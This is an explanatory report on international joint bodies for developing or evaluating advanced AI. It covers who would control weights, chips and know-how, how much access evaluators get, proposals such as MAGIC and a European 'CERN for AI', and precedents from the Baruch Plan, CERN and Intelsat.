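# International joint institutions for developing or evaluating AI, and who controls their core technology

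## What is a joint AI institution, and what is the core technology it would control?

An international joint AI institution is an organisation through which several states or companies build or test advanced AI together. Members of a joint development body pool money, computers and staff to train their own AI models. Members of a joint evaluation body examine models, preferably before release and usually built by private companies, to find out whether the models could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon. Even a standing arrangement between two governments' testers would count as an evaluation body.

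Many people first meet the idea as a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that its member states founded in 1954 to share equipment too expensive for any one of them. People use the phrase for different kinds of institution. According to an early Chatham House essay on the proposal, some advocates want an institute that studies AI safety and builds no AI systems of its own. Such an institute would still need its own data centres and access to commercial laboratories' models.

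People also confuse joint bodies with regulators and with scientific panels. A regulator that only sets rules need never touch a model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, expects the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and leaves the testing to those evaluators. (It also leaves "appropriate" undefined in practice, a gap that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to fill.)

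A scientific panel reviews research and reports on it, and can do most of its work from published papers. The United Nations set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members whose three-year term began in February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the panel's mandate as synthesising existing research into annual reports. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) gives its remit as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

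Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divide the possible institutions into four idealised types:

1. a Commission on Frontier AI, which builds expert consensus on opportunities and risks;
2. an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which sets international standards, helps states to apply them and possibly monitors compliance;
3. a Frontier AI Collaborative, which develops or acquires cutting-edge AI and spreads access to it;
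4. an AI Safety Project, which gathers researchers, computing power and models for technical safety research.

The Commission is a scientific panel, and the Collaborative, in its more ambitious form, is a joint development body. Joint evaluation appears as auditing in the Governance Organization and as research in the Safety Project, rather than as a separate category. This may be because the paper came out before governments opened the first AI safety institutes, the public bodies that now test advanced models.

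### The parts of the core technology

A joint body needs close access to the core technology, meaning whatever a participant would need to reproduce or run the AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs, which are data, algorithms and compute (processing power), and adds the people who combine them into a trained model. It describes data, algorithms and trained models as intangible goods that are hard to control because people can share them easily. Chips, by contrast, are physical and come from a supply chain that a few firms dominate.

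The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. The file is easy to copy for anyone who can access it. Many leading companies withhold it by keeping it on servers they control and selling the model's answers through an interface. It is very hard to prove that someone who deleted the file kept no other copy, so a member that leaves a joint body with the weights should be treated as having them permanently. Somebody without the weights can also gain part of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

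Code is as easy to copy as weights. Training methods are even harder to control, because a good one can be short enough to remember, and a laboratory can keep it secret only while everyone who knows it stays quiet. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, a network design published in 2017. Its inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers already had, so the advance came from the idea, which nobody could withdraw once it was published.

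Companies often guard how they select their data. Much of the raw text comes from the public internet, and they compete on how they filter it, mix it and add to it. A member can therefore disclose a good deal about a dataset without sharing the data itself, which it could not take back. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure. A company could name the topics and websites it excluded. It could also give the proportion of material with both civilian and military uses. At the third level, it would provide a full breakdown, including how it curated the set, and a competitor could then replicate the work.

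Chips are an exception to almost all of this. Having a chip doesn't enable anyone to make another. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, so outsiders have some chance of noticing them. Suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, the data centre's operator can switch them off, and the host government can seize them. These measures can't recover a model that somebody has already trained on the chips and copied elsewhere.

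Know-how is the skill of the staff. It spreads slowly, through working together, and cannot be stolen by copying a file. Because it spreads this way, a joint laboratory can hardly withhold it from its members' scientists, and they take it home when they leave. Charnock and colleagues warn that even evaluators could unintentionally pass tacit knowledge between the companies they review.

A joint body that wants to be able to undo a decision to share is thus left with one real lever, the chips.

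### Four powers inside the word "control"

A proposal that gives members "control" over a joint model could mean any of four things. Legal ownership is the right to sell or license the model. Custody is physical and technical possession of the weights or the chips. Usage rights are permission to run the model for one's own purposes. Veto power is the power to stop a training run or a release.

Different parties can hold each of these, as a dispute in June 2026 showed. Anthropic, an American AI company, owned two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and had customers in many countries. On 12 June the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled both models for all customers because it saw no other way to comply. Jurisdiction was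 enough for the government to do this without owning the models or having custody of them.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. The US Department of Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The EU had been given a right to use Mythos but no control over the underlying technology.

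The company said in its statement that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, and that this order did not meet that standard. A joint body would face the same problem with its host state, the country where its data centres and staff are located and whose law applies to them. However the treaty allots votes among members, the host state can still break it and shut down the computers.

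The scope of the veto also matters. Chatham House points out that restricting models just before release does nothing to slow development. If a body can veto only release, a finished model may still be stored on a server, where its custodian can run it and a thief can copy it.

Custody can change without a change in ownership. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear arsenal, tested Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the tests took place in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Anthropic still owned Claude, but the government controlled who could enter the environment where it ran.

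### From a chat window to a full copy

The right to use a model comes in degrees, and the degree of access determines what testers can find. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Having a full copy of the weights goes one step beyond white-box access.

| Level | What a tester can do | What the owner exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface (black-box) | Send questions and read answers; sometimes read the model's written reasoning or query a version without refusal training | Behaviour only |
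| Fine-tuning and partial internals (grey-box) | Train the model further on the tester's own data; see the probabilities behind each word and some inner activity | Clues to the design, such as the model's size |
| Internal inspection (white-box) | View and change the model's internal states; fine-tune it in any way | Enough, potentially, to reconstruct some of the weights |
| Full copy | Run, alter and keep the model on the tester's own machines | The model itself, permanently |

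Testers want the deeper access further down this table because they can't ask a model everything a user might type. They may miss a dangerous ability, and Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes this less likely. Most outside testers still have only the kinds of access near the top. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, calls black-box access typical of current third-party evaluations, using the term for any access through an external interface that hides the internals.

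Researchers disagree about whether thorough testing requires a full copy of a model. The early Chatham House essay reports researchers' concern that designing good tests may require the ability to copy a model, which would hurt the owner's business and could spread the model before anyone had tested it properly. Charnock and colleagues think these problems can mostly be avoided through structured access, in which testers work through a controlled interface, possibly with some of the internal tools, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Their case is more detailed, but they concede that the privacy-preserving tools for the deepest access still need to become more efficient and less cumbersome.

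Two governments could sign an agreement promising "white-box access" and expect quite different things, because the term is defined in different ways. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines it as possession of the weights, the training data and the pipeline that produced them, which usually only the owner has. Under Charnock and colleagues' definition, a tester can have white-box access without possessing any of these.

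The usefulness of access also depends on how long testers have it. Four days of full internal access may be less useful than a month with only a chat window. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had less than a week.

### What the testers hide

Those who test a model also have information to protect, as its owner does. A test question is useful only while the developer hasn't seen it, since a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass, deliberately or by accident. Governments also hold information that they aren't allowed to show a company. Anthropic says it met this problem when it worked with the NNSA to build a filter for conversations about nuclear topics. The agency had to keep certain information classified, and the company had to protect its users' data. The agency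 wrote a list of warning signs that itrated low enough in classification to share, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial conversations from the agency's examples, and the agency checked whether the filter had labelled them correctly. Neither side gave the other access to its files, but a reader can still learn something about what the government worries about from even a cleaned-up list.

Suppose two allied states test a company's model before release, and the company is based in the first state. The company has to give both testing teams more access than its customers get. OpenAI, for instance, gave the UK's AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, model versions with certain guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. If the first state wants to check for nuclear weapons knowledge, it must reveal classified questions to the company or bring the model into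 a classified facility, where the second state's testers may have no clearance. The second state has its own questions, so to agree on a result, the two governments must share their questions or trust each other's scores. If one team finds a weakness in the safeguards, someone must also decide whether to tell the other team before the company has fixed it.

The United States and Britain are in roughly this position. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers from both governments had access to its systems at various stages of development. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American counterpart of the British institute. Its agreements with companies support testing in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Britain's access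 is less secure. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, although comparable American organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the story without independently confirming it, and notes that Anthropic had given no public explanation.

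In late 2026 the strongest models come from a handful of American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese developers are the main alternative, and several of them publish their weights for anyone to download. Chatham House wrote in July that most other countries depend on some part of the American technology stack, while some prefer the open Chinese models.

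## Should a joint body be the only developer of advanced AI or one among several?

A joint development body could replace the companies that build today's strongest models, merge them, or operate alongside them. In an exclusive project, members agree that nobody else may train AI above a set level, so private companies would have to stop developing the most advanced models. Most proposals do not call for exclusivity, though a few would create a near-monopoly if they succeeded.

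### One laboratory and a ban

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the plainest exclusive design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. A treaty would create one highly secure institution and make it the only place in the world allowed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term without an agreed definition that usually means AI able to outperform people at most economically valuable work. They argue that testing a finished model comes too late if a system can become dangerous during training, so somebody has to be able to watch the training run and stop it. They think this requires putting all such runs in one place.

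Signatories would enforce the ban by restricting compute. Each would order its cloud providers to block any training run above a threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). That was strict even in 2023. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, or 20 times the threshold, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Signatories would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them, their designs or the equipment for making them to non-signatories.

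The laboratory's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would move slowly to more capable systems, and if they didn't, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. The machines would have no internet connection. A neutral country such as Singapore would host the laboratory, and staff would accept background checks, lifestyle monitoring and the threat of prison for leaks.

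Any state could join, ideally with the United States and China as champions, but only a vetted group of scientists would work on the most advanced research. The first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Every member would get the results, since a discovery costs little to copy. General-purpose systems would come later, and the members would divide the profits through a mechanism that Hausenloy and colleagues have not designed.

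Existing companies could go on selling narrow systems for jobs such as medical imaging or fraud detection. They would lose their frontier work, and the paper proposes no compensation for that loss and no budget for the laboratory. It also sets political feasibility aside, apart from suggesting that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans.

### A European laboratory beside the companies

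The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has worked out a non-exclusive design in much more detail. In 2024 Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, put the cost of a competitive European laboratory at €30–35 billion over three years. Their central estimate is €31.5 billion:

| Item | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | €13 billion | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" at €65,000 each |
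| Connections between chips | €5 billion | A mark-up on the price of the chips |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | 470 megawatts at €14 million per megawatt |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and governance |

(The stated assumptions about power give an energy bill nearer €0.9 billion, which hardly changes the total.) Nearly four-fifths of the money goes on chips, the connections between them and the buildings that house them. Juijn and colleagues call the total large but comparable to existing programmes such as the EU Chips Act. Microsoft alone was then spending $19 billion a quarter on data centres. Europe would also need to keep spending after the initial outlay, because AI chips last about four years.

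The purpose is partly scientific and partly economic. Juijn and colleagues don't want Europe to compete with the American companies by using the same method, because the companies have better infrastructure and years of confidential know-how. They would instead run three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches to making AI trustworthy, and they accept that any of these might fail. The follow-up, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), reserves at least a quarter of the laboratory's resources for this kind of basic research, to keep quick commercial wins from crowding it out.

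The founding members would be the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and could use the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and get the low-security work, such as products that run in the cloud. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had paid, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. A government that shared technology without permission could lose access or membership.

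Petropoulos and colleagues chose the joint undertaking as the legal form, in large part because it is quick to set up. A joint undertaking is an EU body for public-private research, created under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). It can take money from companies, set its own terms of employment and sell what it develops. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing joint undertaking, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas a new treaty organisation modelled on the original CERN would take years.

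EuroHPC is a less encouraging precedent for hiring. EU auditors reported that it had struggled to recruit specialists and had reached 36 staff. The AI laboratory would need 3,000. Countries outside the EU take part in EuroHPC through their association with EU research programmes, so Britain, Switzerland and Canada would probably keep their seats only as long as those agreements lasted.

Companies would help fund the laboratory and advise it, but they would have no vote. They would also be the main channel for its output. The laboratory would openly publish the weights of its early models. Once a model looked too dangerous to publish, the laboratory would license the weights to vetted firms in return for funding. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and sell access through its own product team, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The laboratory would therefore release less as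 its models became more powerful, and its members would have to settle for a share of the revenue.

### Merging the existing developers

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot project and grow if the pilot went well. Later it would absorb the remaining frontier projects and seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that such a project would be more legitimate, secure and peaceful than one run by a technology giant or a single state.

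The partnership depends on three other institutions. Governments would regulate large training runs at home, an international agency would check that they did, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. Access to chips is the main reward for joining, and Belfield also wants the benefits of the AI shared widely. He estimates that by 2030 frontier training could require a five-gigawatt data centre and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Five gigawatts is more than ten times the capacity in the European plan. He accepts that the case for the partnership would be much weaker if better algorithms or a slowdown in scaling made such sites unnecessary.

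Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, describes a gradual civilian merger in his late 2024 post *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would go to 3%, and so on, so that nobody took a large risk at any one time. Companies could also make commitments that take effect only when enough others have signed.

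He cares more about the order of work than about who joins. The partners would first build data centres secure enough to resist the best-resourced thieves, then agree on a safety plan, and only then pool their efforts to make AI more capable. He wants the United States to lead from the start, with early roles for its closest intelligence partners and for countries that matter to the chip supply, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. China's inclusion could not be delayed for long.

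Under Brundage's plan, everyone might get limited remote access to the strongest model and freer access to weaker ones. Some weaker models would run in secure data centres abroad, and others would be free to download. Brundage gives no budget. He also leaves open who would profit from the technology, which is a large omission because the plan asks companies to hand over their trade secrets. He expects the companies would need some exemption from competition law.

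Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, would start with the United States and China, which Brundage hopes to bring together eventually. They want both governments to back the same laboratory and make it the best in the world.

### Safety research and containment

A narrower option is a laboratory that does only safety research. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who first suggested a CERN for AI in 2017, now favours one devoted to safety. The AI Safety Project in Ho and colleagues' list of institutions is also of this type. Such a laboratory could publish most of its findings, and it would cost far less than a developer if companies lent it their models. Without their cooperation, it would have to study less advanced models.

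Even a safety laboratory would produce some things it shouldn't publish. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method for getting the same ability from a smaller, more controllable model. The same method would make the largest existing models considerably more powerful.

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, presents the most cautious design. Its precedent is the Biosafety Level 4 laboratory, a sealed facility where scientists handle the deadliest viruses. According to a summary by the trade site PYMNTS, the joint laboratory would borrow these facilities' operating rules and ways of making decisions, protect its research from leaks, and prepare to detect and respond to global security threats from advanced AI. It is meant for countries that have already decided on ambitious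 cooperation, and the paper compares it with a national "AGI Manhattan Project".

The comparison with biology holds better for the work inside the laboratory than for what it produces. A virus laboratory succeeds if the virus never gets out, but the members of an AI laboratory will mostly want to use its models. They will eventually have to allow a model to leave the laboratory, or at least allow people outside to send it questions.

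### Does a single project remove the race?

The main argument for exclusivity is that a developer without rivals can slow down. Brundage applies this argument to a merger and doesn't propose a worldwide ban. Several companies now have similar levels of ability, and each has reason to fear that a rival will overtake it if it stops to fix a safety problem. If their people and computers were combined in one project far ahead of everyone else, that project could take its time, because a smaller developer couldn't catch up even by ignoring safety altogether.

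Much of this depends on who joins. The European laboratory would include neither the American nor the Chinese developers, so the existing race would continue. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would make a large difference with only two member states, provided both governments stopped supporting their own competing projects.

If the right members do join, their lead determines how long they can pause. A joint project that is a year ahead of its best outside rival can stop for about a year in total before the rival catches up. Brundage accepts that outsiders set this limit, and that the project may not know how capable they are. A ban would remove the limit only if it stopped outsiders from advancing, and members couldn't rely on it without some way to detect secret projects.

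Brundage also expects the merger to speed up AI development, because each company has only a fraction of the relevant chips and knows only some of the useful tricks, and the partners would pool them. The members would then be free to go slowly but also able to go very fast, having paid a great deal of money for results. As a safeguard, he proposes settling the security and safety plans beforehand. He thinks even a fairly reckless version might be safer than the present course, though he doesn't try to quantify this.

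Another difficulty is that a lead protects against some dangers better than others. If the worry is that a careless developer will dominate everyone else, it helps for a careful one to be well ahead. But suppose that any model above a certain level can help someone make a biological weapon. Outsiders will reach that level eventually, and a two-year lead for the joint project helps little unless it uses that time to prepare defences. Brundage suspects that some abilities are dangerous in this way, regardless of who develops them first.

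A ban could do something here that a lead cannot, but it would have to keep getting stricter, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the compute threshold over time, but concede that the method may become unworkable if advanced models get small and cheap enough.

The strongest reason for exclusivity may be a different one, which they raise as a limitation of their own plan. Safer designs may perform worse, which researchers call a "safety tax". If they do, customers will prefer unsafe systems for as long as anyone may sell them, and a laboratory that invents a safe alternative will struggle to get it adopted. The Centre for Future Generations is betting that the tax is small or even negative, since people adopt technology that they trust. Its evidence includes a Deloitte finding that organisations which trust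 AI are 26% more likely to adopt it. But an organisation can trust a system that nobody has proved safe, so the finding is poor evidence that buyers would accept a weaker model in exchange for a proof.

### What a monopoly would put at risk

Brundage thinks that a badly designed joint project could make the concentration of power much worse. He proposes keeping the technology in one place but spreading out the decisions about it. Governments and the public would help set the rules for how the AI behaves and how much risk to accept, and the most serious decisions would need approval from many parties. He points to CERN itself, and to electricity companies, which often have a local monopoly and have to serve everybody under government rules.

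Partners can have votes in a joint project without having custody of its technology. If the project were the only developer of advanced AI and its host state shut the partners out, as the American order of June 2026 shut out Anthropic's foreign users, they would have no other supplier. At present, a country that loses access to one company's model can buy from another company or download a Chinese model.

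Members can also misuse their votes without seizing anything. Brundage describes how a member with a secret AI project could vote for caution in the joint laboratory to gain time to catch up. He suggests giving some decisions to people chosen at random, who have no such project to protect. Governments seem unlikely to let people chosen this way decide whether to release a strategically important model, but the problem is real, and each safety veto added to a joint body gives a cheating member another way to slow it down.

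Relying on one laboratory also creates a single point of failure. If its researchers are wrong about how to make a model safe, no other group at the frontier is likely to have tried a different approach, and a successful thief would have access to everything. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They are willing to consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories with independent scientific direction, though this would sacrifice some security and control. Brundage would divide knowledge of the algorithms among separate teams to limit what one defector could take, but he worries that too much division would make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

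Competition doesn't guarantee variety either. Juijn and colleagues argue that private companies mostly copy one another's strategies, so their approaches could all fail for the same reason. A joint laboratory with ten different research programmes might be more diverse than five companies that all use the same method, but its single management or single funder could quickly cancel most of those programmes.

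An exclusive project's dependence on a ban looks worse now than it did in 2023. Developers in several countries have since published the weights of powerful models, and a ban on new training runs would not retrieve them. Petropoulos and colleagues also noted in early 2025 that progress increasingly came from further training after the main run and from letting a model compute for longer while it answers. Regulators could count the extra training towards a limit, but a cap on training would not limit the computing that a finished model does for its users. An exclusive project started today would need wider controls than the original proposal included, including some on models that people already have.

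### Would a non-exclusive laboratory just add a competitor?

The opposite worry is that a joint laboratory without a ban would join the race and make it worse. The European plan gives some grounds for this. Petropoulos and colleagues want the institution to be able to advance the world's most powerful AI systems one day, and to strengthen Europe's economy and security from the start. A company founded with those aims would look like another competitor, and it would publish some of its models for others to build on.

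They answer that the laboratory would focus on problems that companies neglect and adopt safety rules that tighten as its models become more capable, in the hope of starting a "race to the top". The worry is also less pressing because the laboratory would have €31.5 billion, while American budgets were already many times larger. It would be unlikely to overtake anyone soon, and a developer that trails by a year or two puts little pressure on the leaders.

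A laboratory too weak to speed up the race, as this second reply assumes, would also be too weak to slow it. It could still influence the leaders by producing safety methods that they choose to adopt, but their choice would depend on the safety tax. If the tax is low, the laboratory needs a frontier model of its own only to show that the methods work at scale. If it is high, the leaders will ignore the methods until a regulator steps in.

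A laboratory that only does safety research mostly avoids the problem. A merger also avoids it if it absorbs the leading developers and they close their separate projects. Brundage's gradual version has an awkward middle period in which companies have put perhaps 10% of their computers into the joint effort and are racing one another with the rest.

### Would it distract from an inspection agency?

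Some campaigners for binding limits on AI think that a joint developer of any kind is a distraction. They believe the politically realistic version, a European catch-up laboratory, would do little for safety, while the version that would help, a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies, has almost no chance. They argue that enforcement is missing and that more research won't provide it. They would start with a treaty that sets "red lines" and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both endorsed such an inspectorate in some form.

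One reply is that an inspection agency and a joint developer can support each other. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a design in which an inspection agency lets countries accumulate large amounts of compute only if they accept verifiable limits. Frontier training would happen in one joint facility, which would share its models with the world under the agency's supervision. The inspectors would then have fewer sites to monitor, and governments would get something in return for accepting limits. Belfield likewise treats inspection and a shared project as parts of one system.

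The order of events in nuclear history is also less neat than the campaigners suggest. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but it acquired its most important job, policing the rules of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only after the treaty opened for signature in 1968.

The objection still holds against anyone who presents a European laboratory as a substitute for limits on AI. The laboratory is less of a threat as a competitor for political attention, because it needs money and a regulation from the EU, while an inspection agency needs the consent of the US and Chinese governments. The laboratory would become a distraction if governments used it as evidence that they had already dealt with the risk.

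### What the EU has funded

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in 2024 to propose a European AI Research Council where Europe could "pool all of our resources", as it had with CERN. As her new team prepared to take office, a think tank then called the International Centre for Future Generations described the plan as "a concept in search of detailed recommendations".

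The EU's programmes at the time were small and scattered. Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips, mostly older types, in the eight EuroHPC supercomputers. The Commission had announced €800 million for new AI infrastructure over three years, about a fortieth of the cost of their proposed laboratory. A group of 16 member states was trying to build language models in their own languages for less than €100 million in total. Through its AI Factories programme, the EU gave start-ups and researchers access to computing power, but it capped the investment in any one site at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 of the 200,000 chips the laboratory would need.

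In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to mobilise €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, and likened the partnership to a CERN for AI. In November it launched RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, as a pilot with €107 million from the EU research budget. RAISE grew directly out of von der Leyen's research council and coordinates work on AI in science through a virtual institute.

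Neither the gigafactories nor RAISE is a joint development body of the kind in the think tank's blueprint. The gigafactories would provide computers on which companies and researchers could train and own their own models. RAISE has a shared purpose but very little money. At the end of 2025, the EU had split the promise into a plan for shared hardware and a small research network, with no central laboratory to train a common European model.

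## What happened when states shared sensitive technology before?

CERN may be the least useful precedent for a joint AI institution, because its members had few secrets to keep from one another. European leaders who want to pool AI resources usually cite it, but governments have also tried to share nuclear technology and communications satellites, which they had much stronger reasons to guard.

| Project | What members shared | Who held the core technology | Who could use it | Leaks and refusals | Outcome |
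|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Ownership of all dangerous nuclear work | A new UN authority, in the end | States with a licence, for peaceful purposes | The US would have kept its know-how until late in the process; Soviet spies already had some of it | Never set up |
| CERN (1954) | Particle accelerators and results | The laboratory and its members' universities | Any scientist, through publication | Almost nothing secret | Still running |
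| Intelsat (1964) | Satellites, profits and technical data | Mostly American contractors | Members, in return for fees | No access to US military satellite data | Privatised in 2001 |
| Urenco (1970) | Centrifuge designs and a joint business | All three partners | The partners; customers could buy enrichment | A. Q. Khan took designs; later hosts got sealed machines | Still running |
| Eurodif (1973) | The cost and output of one enrichment plant | France | The partners, except Iran | No design for any partner but France; no fuel for Iran | A newer plant replaced the original |

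### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American science during the war, had estimated that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department therefore looked for a way to control the technology internationally. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal, rejected a ban on atomic weapons enforced only by inspection because they saw no prospect of security in it, according to HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*.

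The 1946 *Acheson–Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. The encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan* describes this body as the sole owner of the technology. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a modified version of the proposal to the United Nations that June.

In his speech *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) explained how common ownership would make cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found anybody else running one would not have to work out what it was for. The Authority would also be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives, so that its staff would know enough to recognise misuse. Countries could still run research reactors and some power stations under licence. Baruch admitted that the line between dangerous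 and harmless work would need constant review. The 2023 proposal for a single AGI laboratory has much the same structure, with a compute threshold as the dividing line.

The joint plants would have to be built on some country's territory, and a host that cheated would have a head start on building a bomb. Baruch wanted to spread the plants around the world, but he warned that a government that seized one might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A country starting from nothing might need several years.

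Baruch's timetable was the first big obstacle. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and give the Authority its full know-how only after governments had agreed on a control system, put it into operation and set up punishments for violations. But one of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines to foreigners while the United States still had the only bombs. If the process had then stopped halfway, the Soviet Union would have given up secrets for nothing.

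The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order within a week. The American ambassador, Smith, cabled from Moscow that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. This would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The Americans had good reason to fear this, because the Soviet Union was secretly developing a bomb with information from spies at Los Alamos, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

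The other obstacle was the veto. Acheson and Lilienthal's group had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted Moscow, according to OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Energy Department history. Baruch insisted on penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could block, reasoning that if a country that cheated needed only a year to make a bomb, there was no time for a long debate. But the Soviet Union had few friends at the UN, and its veto was its main protection there.

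On 30 December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that Gromyko again objected to losing the veto and would probably oppose the plan in the Security Council. The lopsided vote must have confirmed Soviet fears about how other countries would vote on penalties. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

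The Baruch Plan might have failed even with a better order of steps. The timetable and the veto gave Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, good reasons to refuse, but the Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that the two men followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

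### CERN

The twelve European states that founded CERN avoided most of these problems by choosing a subject with little military use. Their 1953 convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Each member has one vote on the governing council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income.

CERN's member states risked very little by sharing their research openly, because a country that learned the mass of a new particle could not use it to threaten its neighbours or undercut their industries. Even during the Cold War, CERN's physicists could work with Soviet colleagues on an accelerator near Moscow.

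CERN did produce one technology of enormous commercial value, the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented there to help physicists share information. In 1993 CERN put the software in the public domain. Its member states could give the software away because they had not funded the laboratory to develop software for sale, whereas an AI laboratory's most valuable product would be what its members had paid for.

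CERN shares its research openly, but its members still ended their cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. Russian institutes lost their place in the experiments, though they can still read the published results.

### Intelsat

Communications satellites offered large profits, and the US government also wanted them to help it compete in the Cold War. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by the AI research group Forethought, the government wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, from building its own system, which would probably have served only richer countries.

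In 1962 the US Congress authorised a private company, COMSAT, to create a global communications satellite system with other nations. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to own the system, which became Intelsat, jointly. Members contributed capital and paid for the service they used. In return they received a share of the profits and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. They could also own and run ground stations at home.

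COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies, mostly American, to build it. The agreements entitled members to contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their firms could compete on price and quality. Countries without much of a satellite industry therefore gained little from this at first. The US government also had a monopoly on launchers, so its partners owned shares in satellites they could not have launched themselves.

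Votes depended on use, which the members initially estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over 2,000 kilometres also counted, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share. The United States started with about 60% of the votes. New members reduced the existing members' shares, but their combined votes could not exceed 17%, which kept the United States at or above 50.5%.

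The American share of the votes was enough to block any decision but not to make every decision alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so the Americans also needed some European support. If the members hadn't agreed on a matter such as a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which those three countries could meet without European votes. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

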